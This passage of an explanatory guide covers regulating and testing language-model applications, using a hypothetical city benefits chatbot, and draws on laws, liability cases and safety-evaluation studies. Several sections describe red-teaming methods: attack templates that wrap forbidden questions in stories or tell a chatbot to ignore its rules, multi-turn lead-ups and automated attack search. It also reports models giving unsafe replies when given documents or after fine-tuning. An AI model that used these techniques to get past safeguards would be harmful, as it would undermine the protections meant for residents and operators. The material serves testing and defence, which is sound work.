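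The practical argument for the delay is persuasive for duties that depend on a shared method of measurement, but weaker for the rest. A provider doesn't need a European standard to keep logs, write down foreseeable risks or set a threshold before testing, so lawmakers could have brought in those duties first. Other laws, such as data protection and anti-discrimination rules, apply to Version B from its first day despite the delay.

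### Banks: guidance that leaves language models out

In 2011, American regulators issued guidance on how banks should check their models and manage model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving".

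Within the same loan department, a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will repay is therefore covered, but a language model that reads the borrower's documents and drafts a recommendation is not, even if the loan officer relies more on the language model.

The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, which makes the exclusion less important. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. For tools outside the guidance, a bank is supposed to use its general risk management to decide on controls.

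Much of the guidance would be useful for a language model anyway. It recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get something changed. Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes this impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also recommends validating vendors' products, even though the vendor may not reveal the code or data.

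The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the same guidance, that the regulators would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to gather evidence from the industry and the public, and the requests create no duties. Banks would need further guidance or rules to know what regulators expected of a language model.

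### Medicine: the intended use decides

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also classifies products by their intended use. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whether it contains a language model or a simple formula. A chatbot that tells patients which disease they have is therefore generally a medical device, while a hospital chatbot that books appointments is not.

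Tools for medical staff can fall in between. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or with other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
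4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is awkward for language models because a model's explanation for its advice, however fluent, may not reflect how the model arrived at it. An assistant that quotes the relevant guideline and the patient's test results gives a doctor something to check, so it has a better case for exclusion than one that only names a diagnosis. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so a chatbot that gives the same advice directly to patients does not qualify.

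In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance saying it would generally not enforce device requirements against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency had previously expected such software to offer a list of options. The change makes it easier to sell an assistant to hospitals without FDA review, which leaves more of the checking to them.

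The FDA's review of products that still count as medical devices depends on their risk. The maker of a moderate-risk device can often bring it to market by showing that it is as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale. This gives the maker a target, but only if a suitable product exists. For a new kind of device, the FDA weighs the expected benefits against the risks.

### A law for one kind of chatbot

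Some lawmakers have picked out a single use. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. As enacted, the law requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human
- have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users at risk to crisis services
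- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so Version A would probably fall outside it even in California. The benefits office will still block release if the chatbot gives a routine reply to a suicidal resident, and it can use the statute as an example of what a better response should include.

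A narrow law is easier to follow than the AI Act's general duty to manage risk, because an operator can check whether the three-hour reminder appears. But a narrow law covers only the dangers that legislators thought of, so a companion chatbot that persuades a lonely user to stop taking medication might still comply with it.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Unlike the rules so far, liability law usually applies after somebody has suffered a loss. The best-known case about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from the same reply, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

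British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline appeared to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

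The decision doesn't bind other courts and the sum was small, but the facts are close to Version A's most likely failure. A correct leaflet elsewhere on the city's website may not excuse a wrong deadline in the chatbot. Moffatt claimed against the airline without having to find out who had built the chatbot, so the organisation whose name is on an application should expect the first claim. It is less certain that a resident could recover a lost benefit from a city, because many countries have special rules on the liability of public bodies.

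Someone injured by a product may not have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts may presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

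The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If a hospital assistant recommends the wrong dose and injures a patient, the patient may have a claim against the manufacturer. A family that loses a month's rent support because of Version A would have to rely on other law, even if the same model made both mistakes.

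### How much risk do these rules allow?

The rules in this section mostly impose a duty to manage risk, take care or follow certain procedures. None sets a general error rate that a language model application must stay below. A legal limit on lead in drinking water, by contrast, sets an acceptable level of risk, and a laboratory can measure the lead to determine whether the water passes.

| Rule | What it requires | How much risk is acceptable |
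|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks; test against thresholds set beforehand | Residual risk must be "acceptable"; no figure |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Tell people about AI; mark generated content | Sets no level of risk |
| US bank guidance | Validate and monitor models; excludes generative AI | Each bank sets its own thresholds |
| FDA device rules | Show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | No general figure; sometimes a comparison with an existing product |
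| California's companion chatbot law | Give notices and reminders; maintain a crisis protocol | No error rate; specific measures instead |
| Negligence, as in *Moffatt* | Take reasonable care | A court or tribunal decides afterwards |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people injured by defective products | The safety people are entitled to expect; a court decides |

The EU's bans don't always require a failure rate of zero. The new ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent also covers general image tools that lack adequate safeguards. Safeguards can be adequate under the regulation's preamble if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, but lawmakers did not define "sufficiently" with a number.

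*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while lawmakers were still negotiating, called the European Commission's approach unworkable because it required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable. The article recommended letting people consider reasonableness, costs and benefits when they make that judgment, and involving regulators and affected people more closely. The Act's final text is somewhat softer. It refers to "relevant" residual risk and requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but it still doesn't specify who should judge a risk acceptable, or by what standard.

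IMDA's objection to a universal baseline, that different uses need different levels of accuracy, would also apply to a single number. Without one, though, two software firms could build almost identical benefits tools, set their thresholds at 95% and 99%, and both claim to have followed Article 9. European standards may eventually narrow that range, but they are not ready. Until then, the city should ask Version B's provider which thresholds it chose, when it chose them and why a wrongly refused applicant should find the remaining risk acceptable.

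## Testing the whole application and scoring its answers

A threshold of 95% or 99% means little unless the team has tested the right thing and marked the answers correctly. Quoting the model provider's published safety score would be quickest for the software firm behind the benefits chatbot, but that score usually describes the model on its own, without the city's system prompt, leaflets or filters. The test questions may also differ greatly from those residents would ask. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) points out that one such benchmark, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions.

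### How a safe model can become a less safe application

Giving a model trusted documents can make it less safe, even though it can rely on them instead of guessing. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. An automated judge classified the replies. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the documents, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the questions on its own and 9.2% with documents, and the number of risk categories in which it failed rose from seven to all 16.

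Harmful information in the Wikipedia paragraphs explains only some of the unsafe replies. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs contained any, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time when the paragraphs were safe. An and colleagues read a sample of these replies to safe paragraphs. In some, the model put harmless information to a bad use, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added knowledge of its own that it had not given when asked directly. The researchers suspect that summarising documents is too unlike the situations in a model's safety training, though they did not test this.

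In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran a more controlled version of the experiment. They asked five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions and chose the documents themselves, so that a poor search program could not affect the result. Every model gave the most unsafe replies when a document contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic without the answer, three of the models did no worse, or barely worse, than without documents. Phi-4 became slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5 became clearly less safe. All five were safest with unrelated documents. Safe documents can therefore make a model less safe, but this depends heavily on the model.

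The results with unrelated documents matter for Version A because leaflets about rent support are unrelated to most of the dangerous things a prankster might ask. The chatbot could score well for that reason alone. When the documents were unrelated, many of the refusals were only statements that the documents lacked the information, which is different from declining to help. If the office later added a staff guide explaining how fraudsters forge payslips, the chatbot might answer a resident who asked how to forge one.

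Ranking models without documents can also be misleading. An and colleagues concluded that the model that is safest without documents would probably also be safest with them, and their rankings mostly support that. But in the later experiment, Qwen-2.5 ranked third of five without documents and last when a document contained the answer.

There is less evidence on how changing the instructions affects safety. An and colleagues found that models told to use only the documents produced unsafe answers at nearly the same rate as models told to use their own knowledge as well, but this was only one of many possible changes. Earlier studies that Goh and colleagues cite found that small changes to a system prompt could weaken safety. The software firm can't know in advance whether an edit to its prompt will do this, so it should repeat the tests after each one.

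Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Zephyr's makers fine-tuned it from a Mistral model and deliberately removed the safeguards. Even without documents, it gave unsafe replies to 38.5% of the questions, compared with 8.7% and 20.5% for the two Mistral models in the same experiment. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differ in other ways. Accidental loss of safeguards is more worrying for a benefits office. Goh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also made a model less safe. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) lists the unintended loss of safeguards during fine-tuning as an open problem.

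Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current commercial model. But the experiments still give developers a reason to test the finished application, because its other parts can change how the model behaves.

### The GovTech Singapore pilot

Goh and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, describe how the agency tested two chatbots that were awaiting public release. Stakeholders worried that people would abuse the chatbots. The testers wanted a rough measure of how well each one resisted simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user, and did not try to prove that either was safe.

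The team began with a taxonomy of risks, which it organised into three categories:

- Undesirable content, which could distress people or damage the agency's reputation.
- Specialised advice, such as medical, legal or financial advice, which people might follow because it came from a government chatbot.
- Political content, which could make the public service appear partisan.

It then divided these into subcategories, but only where a finer distinction would call for a different remedy. Hateful content has levels of severity, for instance, because discriminatory language might lead to a warning and outright hate speech to a ban. Medical, legal and financial advice are separate so that a team can leave out tests that don't suit its product. A chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical matters, so its team would skip the medical tests.

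The team then wrote 1,600 basic prompts, each aimed at a single risk so that a failure would be easy to attribute. It applied templates for known attacks to these prompts, creating 33,600 intermediate ones, 21 for each basic prompt. A template might wrap a forbidden question in a story or tell the chatbot to ignore its rules. Keeping the two levels separate let the team see how much worse each chatbot did when users tried harder to get around its rules.

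The team tested each chatbot only from outside, a method called black-box testing. A program sent prompts to the application and collected the replies, without access to the system prompt, the documents or the filters. The team could therefore run the same tests on two products with quite different designs, and the replies came from the complete application, as a user's would. But testers can't tell from a bad reply alone which part of the application caused it, so they need component tests to find the cause.

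The team used refusal as a stand-in for safety, so a reply passed if the chatbot declined the request. Ordinary moderation software, which looks for hate, violence or sexual content, would have missed some important failures. Goh and colleagues give the example of a shop's refund chatbot that responds kindly and sensibly to a question about self-harm. Moderation software would not flag the reply, but the shop may not want its chatbot to discuss self-harm at all. The team found that a language model was best at identifying refusals because it could recognise the different ways the two chatbots declined.

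Goh and colleagues warn that an application with a perfect safety score can still carry risk, because the prompts are a limited sample and the judge makes mistakes. They add that a poor score doesn't necessarily rule out release, since a login requirement, for example, may deter most attackers. They also note that the score doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%.

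The pilot revealed risks early enough for developers to fix them before release, and stakeholders became more confident. GovTech then began building Litmus, a shared testing platform, and Sentinel, a platform for guardrails. The paper doesn't report either chatbot's score or how much the scores improved, only that the chatbots responded notably differently. It usefully describes a workable process, but the evidence that the process made the chatbots safer is the team's own account.

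For Version A, refusal is a poor measure of safety in at least two cases. The chatbot's worst likely failure is giving the wrong appeal deadline to someone who asked an ordinary question, and the right response to that question is an accurate answer. If a resident mentions suicide, a bare refusal could be dangerous, but this method would count it as a pass. The method can also be too strict. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found many replies that neither refused nor caused harm, such as one that warned against intercepting other people's network traffic and explained how to protect against it.

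The benefits office could copy GovTech's attack prompts and its practice of testing the application only from the outside, but it would need a separate set of ordinary questions with correct answers written by its own staff. Before testing, it would also have to define an acceptable reply to someone in crisis.

### Looking for failures that nobody has listed

GovTech's prompts cover the risks in its taxonomy, and red teaming can find others. A red team might include security specialists, caseworkers and people who have claimed benefits. Its members can disguise a request, pose as an official or lead up to a forbidden question over several harmless messages. Developers can also use another language model to write far more attacks, or use software that adjusts an attack automatically. Some of that software needs access to the model's internal numbers, which the city doesn't have.

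The team should direct these attacks at the application itself. An and colleagues found that prompts designed to defeat a model on its own often failed once the model had documents to read. Designing the prompts around particular documents helped, but rewording a question could change which documents the search program returned. A red team that only reuses attacks known to work on the bare model may therefore miss attacks that work on the application and report that it is secure.

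Automated search works more like breeding than guessing. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested language models and in-car assistants with it, including two industrial systems from BMW. For a navigation assistant, the method runs roughly as follows:

1. Describe each request as a set of features. Some concern its content, such as the type of restaurant and minimum rating. Others concern its style, such as politeness or slang, or errors such as missing words.
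2. Pick 20 combinations at random and have a language model write a request for each.
3. Send the requests to the assistant and score how well it responds.
4. Keep the combinations that produced the worst responses, swap features between them and change a few at random.
5. Repeat until time runs out.

Without further guidance, the search tends to keep finding the same kind of failure. Sorokin and colleagues therefore added a reward for requests that differed from the failures already found, and regularly replaced some of the unsuccessful requests with new combinations. They ran more than a million tests across 18 system-model pairings, giving each search two hours.

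Guided search found significantly more failures than random testing in most of the pairings. On an open-source navigation assistant running GPT-5, random testing found an average of 56 failures, the search without the reward for variety found 209, and the two versions with the reward found 128 and 116. The failures from the search without the reward were less varied, however. Among equal numbers of failures from each method, that search covered 81% of the known types, compared with 85% and 88% for the versions with the reward and 88% for random testing. On BMW's prototype for controlling windows, lights and heating, guided search had no significant advantage over random testing with two of the three models.

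For a benefits office, variety probably matters more than the count, since 50 versions of one misunderstanding may need only one fix. The features for Version A could be the type of benefit, the resident's circumstances, the tone and the spelling.

The share of failures in such a search does not measure the chatbot's error rate, because the search seeks out questions that cause trouble. Not every failure is dangerous either, since a navigation assistant could fail for being long-winded. The count also depends on an automated judge. The researchers checked theirs against human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of real failures the judge finds with the share of its reported failures that are real. The judge scored 0.96 for car controls, 0.79 for unsafe content and 0.71 for the quality of navigation replies, where 1 is perfect.

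### People, classifiers and judges

People who know the subject are still the best available reference for judging replies, but they are slow, often disagree, and can't read every reply when each chatbot gets 33,600 prompts. In a study by Sorokin and colleagues, ten BMW participants rated the navigation assistant's replies. Their agreement was 0.62 on whether a reply addressed the request and 0.43 on whether it was direct enough, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benefits office can expect close agreement on whether "28 days" is correct and much less on whether a reply is sympathetic.

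Classifiers are models trained to sort text into fixed categories, such as safe and unsafe. They are fast and inexpensive to run, but their categories may not match the application's risks. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes a benchmark built from real questions to chatbots, on which classifiers trained on earlier collections of harmful text did poorly.

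Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three widely available safety classifiers on the same replies. The table shows the share of replies that each classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over the five models and four document conditions.

| Topic of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
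| Suicide | 11.8% | 22.5% | 18.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All topics | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma hardly ever flagged a reply about fraud, although the overall rates look similar. It checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so fraud may fall outside its policies. A benefits office that chose it based on the last row would have almost no protection against one of the offences most relevant to its work. Agreement between pairs of classifiers on individual replies ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, on the same kind of scale used for the BMW raters.

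An automated judge based on a general language model is more flexible because the team can write the marking instructions in ordinary words. It also seems to do better when it is given the right answer. In the same study, a Claude model that compared replies with a reference answer agreed with human reviewers on 95–96% of a sample of 100. Agreement fell to 85% when a judge had to decide whether and why a model had refused. The reviewers were the paper's own authors, so outsiders might have agreed with the judges less often. The benefits office can make the judge's task easier by supplying the correct deadline with each test question instead of asking whether the reply seems accurate.

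A judge's findings help only if they reach the people who decide on release. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a restaurant-ordering agent that their company had deployed for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns, a built-in judge scored them, and people reviewed the full transcripts. In 100 conversations, the automated release check reported no failures, but the human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

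The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of a later set of 220 conversations, although the paper's title suggests a judge that can't see most problems. Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the customer's order or the step at which the customer confirms it. The scoring form only had categories for understanding the customer, matching the brand's tone and personalising the reply, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand tone. The release check didn't use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

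Zhang and colleagues studied their own product, so the exact figures won't apply elsewhere, but other applications could plausibly have similar defects. One test customer mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming the order. To handle that safely, the agent has to check the allergy against drinks ordered several turns earlier, and a judge that scores only the politeness of the last reply won't detect a failure to do so. Version A could fail in the same way if a resident mentions a disabled child early on and the chatbot later omits the support available for disabled children.

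The city can check for this with fairly little effort by planting known failures in a few test conversations, including some that become apparent only over several turns, and seeing whether each one appears in the release report.

### When the same policy has different wording

Automated judges usually work from a written policy, and two policies that mean the same thing should produce the same verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave four inexpensive language models up to 500 records of AI agents at work and asked whether each agent had broken a safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and three people checked that each rewrite kept the same prohibitions, exceptions and standard of proof.

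Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts, so the researchers first ran each prompt three times. Pairs of verdicts disagreed in 0.7% to 6.8% of cases, depending on the model. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy, without altering them, flipped a further 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and rearranging the sentences flipped a further 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Some of the flips involved clear cases, such as an agent that had correctly refused an illegal request.

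Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change verdicts. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. The switch had a several times larger effect on every judge than rewording did, so the judges clearly responded to what the policy required. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The effect of wording is still large enough to matter when an application is close to its threshold.

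A stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, reduced the problem. Its verdicts changed no more often after rewording than when the identical prompt was repeated, although 6.3% of those repeated verdicts still disagreed. Its results come from 200 records, and none of the policies in the study was as long as a real benefits manual.

The benefits office should therefore fix the wording of the judge's policy before testing and store it with the results. If the safety score rises from 94% to 97% after a month's work, the team should first check whether anyone has edited the policy. The office also has to decide how strict to be, and as the 32–71% range shows, that decision affects the score more than most engineering will.

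### Correcting a judge's score

A judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out. It raises false alarms about acceptable answers and misses some unsafe ones, and the share it flags is a mixture of both errors. Two numbers describe how often they happen. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Then:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

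Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect tests, such as disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use it to estimate the share of answers that are correct, but the algebra is the same for the share that are unsafe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for failure rates.

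As an illustration, take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 that flags 5% of Version A's answers. The corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.02 / 0.77, which is about 2.6%. In 10,000 answers, the result would look like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 208 | 52 | 260 |
| Acceptable | 292 | 9,448 | 9,740 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

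Most of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge is right about 97% of acceptable answers, because acceptable answers far outnumber unsafe ones. Unsafe answers are about half as common as the raw figure suggests, but the judge still passed 52 of them. The correction estimates how many there are but doesn't identify them, so it can't satisfy a hard gate. A person or an exact check has to look for leaked claims.

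To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. The sample has to include answers the judge passed, because any failures it missed will be among them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports both figures for a different task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. Measured against known labels for 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968.

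Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true scores, using a judge that wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected 10% of correct ones. The usual 95% confidence interval almost never contained the true score without the correction, but did about 95% of the time with it. So the method works when its assumptions hold, but a release team can easily break them in several ways.

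When failures are rare, a small error in estimating the judge's specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. In the illustration, the corrected rate would be zero if the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, and 5.1% if it were 0.99. Three false alarms in a sample of 100 acceptable answers are compatible with either specificity. Reporting "2.6%" without a range therefore implies far more precision than the estimate has.

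A weak judge makes this worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the denominator is 0.1, so any error in the numerator becomes ten times larger. If the flagged rate is lower than the judge's normal rate of false alarms, the formula gives a negative answer. Researchers usually report that as zero, but it may only mean that their estimate of the specificity is wrong. If a judge flags nothing, as in the ordering agent's release check, the formula can't give an estimate above zero, however many defects there are.

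The judge must also make mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the human-marked sample. Lee and colleagues show that if it does, the correction still works when unsafe answers become more or less common. But the classifiers' results varied greatly by topic, and rewording a policy changed some judges' verdicts, so the office should measure sensitivity and specificity again when it changes the judge, rewrites the policy or adds a new kind of question.

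People could instead spend the same time marking a random sample of the application's answers. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Direct human marking gave the more precise estimate every time, though using a judge was more precise on an easier benchmark. By their formula, direct marking is also more precise in the illustration above, because judges have the greatest advantage when about half the answers are bad. An automated judge is still useful to the benefits office for comparing many versions of the chatbot, since one human-marked sample can be used for all of them if the judge's error rates don't change. For the final estimate before release, it may be better to have caseworkers read a random sample.

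### How teams were evaluating agents in 2025

Many teams seem to have reached a similar conclusion without working through the algebra. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that organisations had already put to use. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in full production and six running pilots with real users. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot. All the data are from April to November 2025.

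The headline figures come from different groups, and the survey questions were optional, so the number of answers varies.

| Finding | Share | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Use people to check outputs | 74% | 31 survey respondents with deployed systems |
| Use a language model as a judge | 52% | The same 31 |
| Use rule-based checks | 42% | The same 31 |
| Evaluate without a formal benchmark | 75% | The 20 interviewed teams |
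| Use models without further training | 70% | The 20 interviewed teams |
| Allow at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents with deployed systems |

The 74% means that 23 of the 31 respondents used human evaluation. Pan and colleagues describe them as depending primarily on it, but respondents could choose several methods, so some may have relied more on another. In the same group, 39% combined human checks with an automated judge. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people review some of its scores. Some teams sent experts the answers the judge scored with low confidence, along with a random sample of those it scored with high confidence. The benefits office could do the same, and the random sample would help to find errors the judge missed.

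Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 (75%) had no benchmark. The other five had built their own, one from scratch and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Teams without one gave practical reasons. Regulated fields had little public data, and two teams that built their own test material spent months collecting and labelling it. Products that varied from client to client needed different tests for each. Some results also took a long time to arrive. An insurance team, for example, might learn of its agent's mistake only when a patient's approval was late or the money was lost.

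These findings describe what teams did, which may not be what made their agents safe. The researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and organisations with failed projects had less reason to take part. The models have also changed a lot since 2025. The figures are best treated as a snapshot of fairly successful teams rather than a current industry average.

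The 15 teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests instead of benchmarks. In an A/B test, different users receive different versions and the team compares the results. These methods may be reasonable for an internal tool whose users are experts and can correct its mistakes. About half of the deployed agents in the survey served an organisation's own employees. An A/B test of Version A would give some residents the worse chatbot while the team found out which version was better, and a resident who missed an appeal deadline might never report it.

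## Locating the cause of a failure

Suppose a caseworker reads a sample of Version A's answers and finds a wrong one. A resident asked whether someone earning €2,000 a month could get help with rent, and the chatbot replied that the limit was €1,900, but the city had raised it to €2,100 in July. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of research on agents, points out that an application built on a language model can instead fail silently. The software firm therefore knows that the answer is wrong but not which part of the application caused the error.

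It is tempting to add "always use the latest income limit" to the system prompt, but that would achieve nothing if nobody had loaded the new leaflet. Finding the cause first usually takes these steps:

1. Reproduce the failure by asking the same question many times and counting the wrong answers.
2. Read the trace, which is the application's record of what each part received and produced.
3. Look for similar failures and group them, since one cause may explain many.
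4. Test the suspected component on its own.
5. Replace one part at a time, leaving everything else unchanged, and see whether the answer changes.
6. Fix the fault and ask the original question again, at least as many times as before.
7. Rerun the old tests, in case the fix has broken something else.

If the chatbot gives the old limit in one reply out of five, it has an 11% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row, so ten good answers after a fix could be luck. The chance of twenty in a row is about 1%. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) surveyed Microsoft staff who build products with language models. About 66% reported that evaluations using these models were unreliable and often needed several attempts to show whether an issue was real. Fewer than 3% of the people invited responded, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

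The test can also be at fault. IMDA warns that a very low score sometimes comes from a faulty automated judge. In this example, somebody should check that the reference answer has the July figure, because a test with last year's answer would mark the correct limit as wrong.

### What a useful trace contains

For Version A, the trace should contain the resident's message before and after the input filter, the passages the search returned, and the full text the application sent to the model. It should also contain the model's version and settings, its raw reply, and the reply that appeared on the screen. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected similar records for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of failures in agents. They placed a small program between the agents and the model to copy every request, reply and tool interaction without altering the agents.

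Logs that keep only the outputs are much less useful. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures in an earlier collection of output-only logs and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. If a model replies "€1,900", it may have misread the text it received or correctly copied an old leaflet, and developers need to see that text to tell which. Complete traces contain what residents type about their income and families, so the city has to limit who can read them.

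### One wrong income limit, four possible causes

The wrong limit could have entered at four points. The new leaflet might be missing from the knowledge base, or the search might have returned last year's leaflet instead. The model might have received the right passage and misread it. Or an output filter might have changed a correct answer. Suppose the firm had added a filter that replaces any amount that differs from a list of approved figures. If nobody updated the list in July, the filter would replace the correct limit with the old one.

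Developers can separate these causes with two checks. The first is whether the text sent to the model contained €2,100. If it did not, the fault occurred before the model ran, and searching the knowledge base directly shows whether the leaflet is missing or the application's search failed to find it. If the figure was there, the fault occurred later, and the model's raw reply shows whether the model or the filter introduced the old limit.

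| Possible cause | What the firm would observe | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | No document in the knowledge base contains the new limit | Load the new leaflet and ask again |
| Wrong passage retrieved | The new leaflet is in the knowledge base, but its limit is not in the text sent to the model | Insert the right passage by hand; the answer should become correct |
| Passage misread | The text sent to the model contains €2,100, but the raw reply says €1,900 | Send the same text repeatedly, then again without the old leaflet or other confusing passages |
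| Filter altered the answer | The raw reply says €2,100, but the screen shows €1,900 | Switch off the filter in a test copy |

A failure may have more than one cause. After the firm loads the new leaflet, the search may still rank the old one higher because its wording is closer to the resident's question. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because causes can interact. The firm should therefore run the question through the whole application again after each repair, even when the repaired part now works.

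If the leaflet was missing, loading it will correct this answer but won't prevent similar errors. To prevent those, the city has to find out why nobody loaded the leaflet in July, which it can't learn from a trace.

### Testing the parts

IMDA describes two ways to test a component. The team can test it in isolation, or run the whole application with and without it and compare the results. Testing in isolation is better for finding a specific fault, while the comparison can reveal problems that arise only when components work together.

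To test retrieval on its own, the team needs a set of questions, the passages the search returned for each, and the passages it should have returned. Precision is the share of returned passages that were needed, and recall is the share of needed passages that were returned. Suppose the question about rent needs two passages, one giving the limit and one explaining what counts as income. If the search returns five passages, including only one of these two, its precision is 20% and its recall is 50%.

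IMDA suggests improving recall first because models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If recall is high and the answers are still wrong, too much irrelevant text may be the problem. A team without a list of the right passages can use an automated judge to rate whether each returned passage is relevant, but this measures only precision. For example, the judge could rate last year's leaflet as fully relevant to a question about income limits, even if the search missed this year's leaflet.

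The next test checks grounding, meaning whether the retrieved passages support the statements in the answer. A low score suggests that the model is misreading the passages or adding claims that aren't in them. But a high score would not rule out the failure in this example. If the search returned only the old leaflet, the answer "the limit is €1,900" would be fully grounded but wrong, so the benefits office also needs to check its documents against the current rules.

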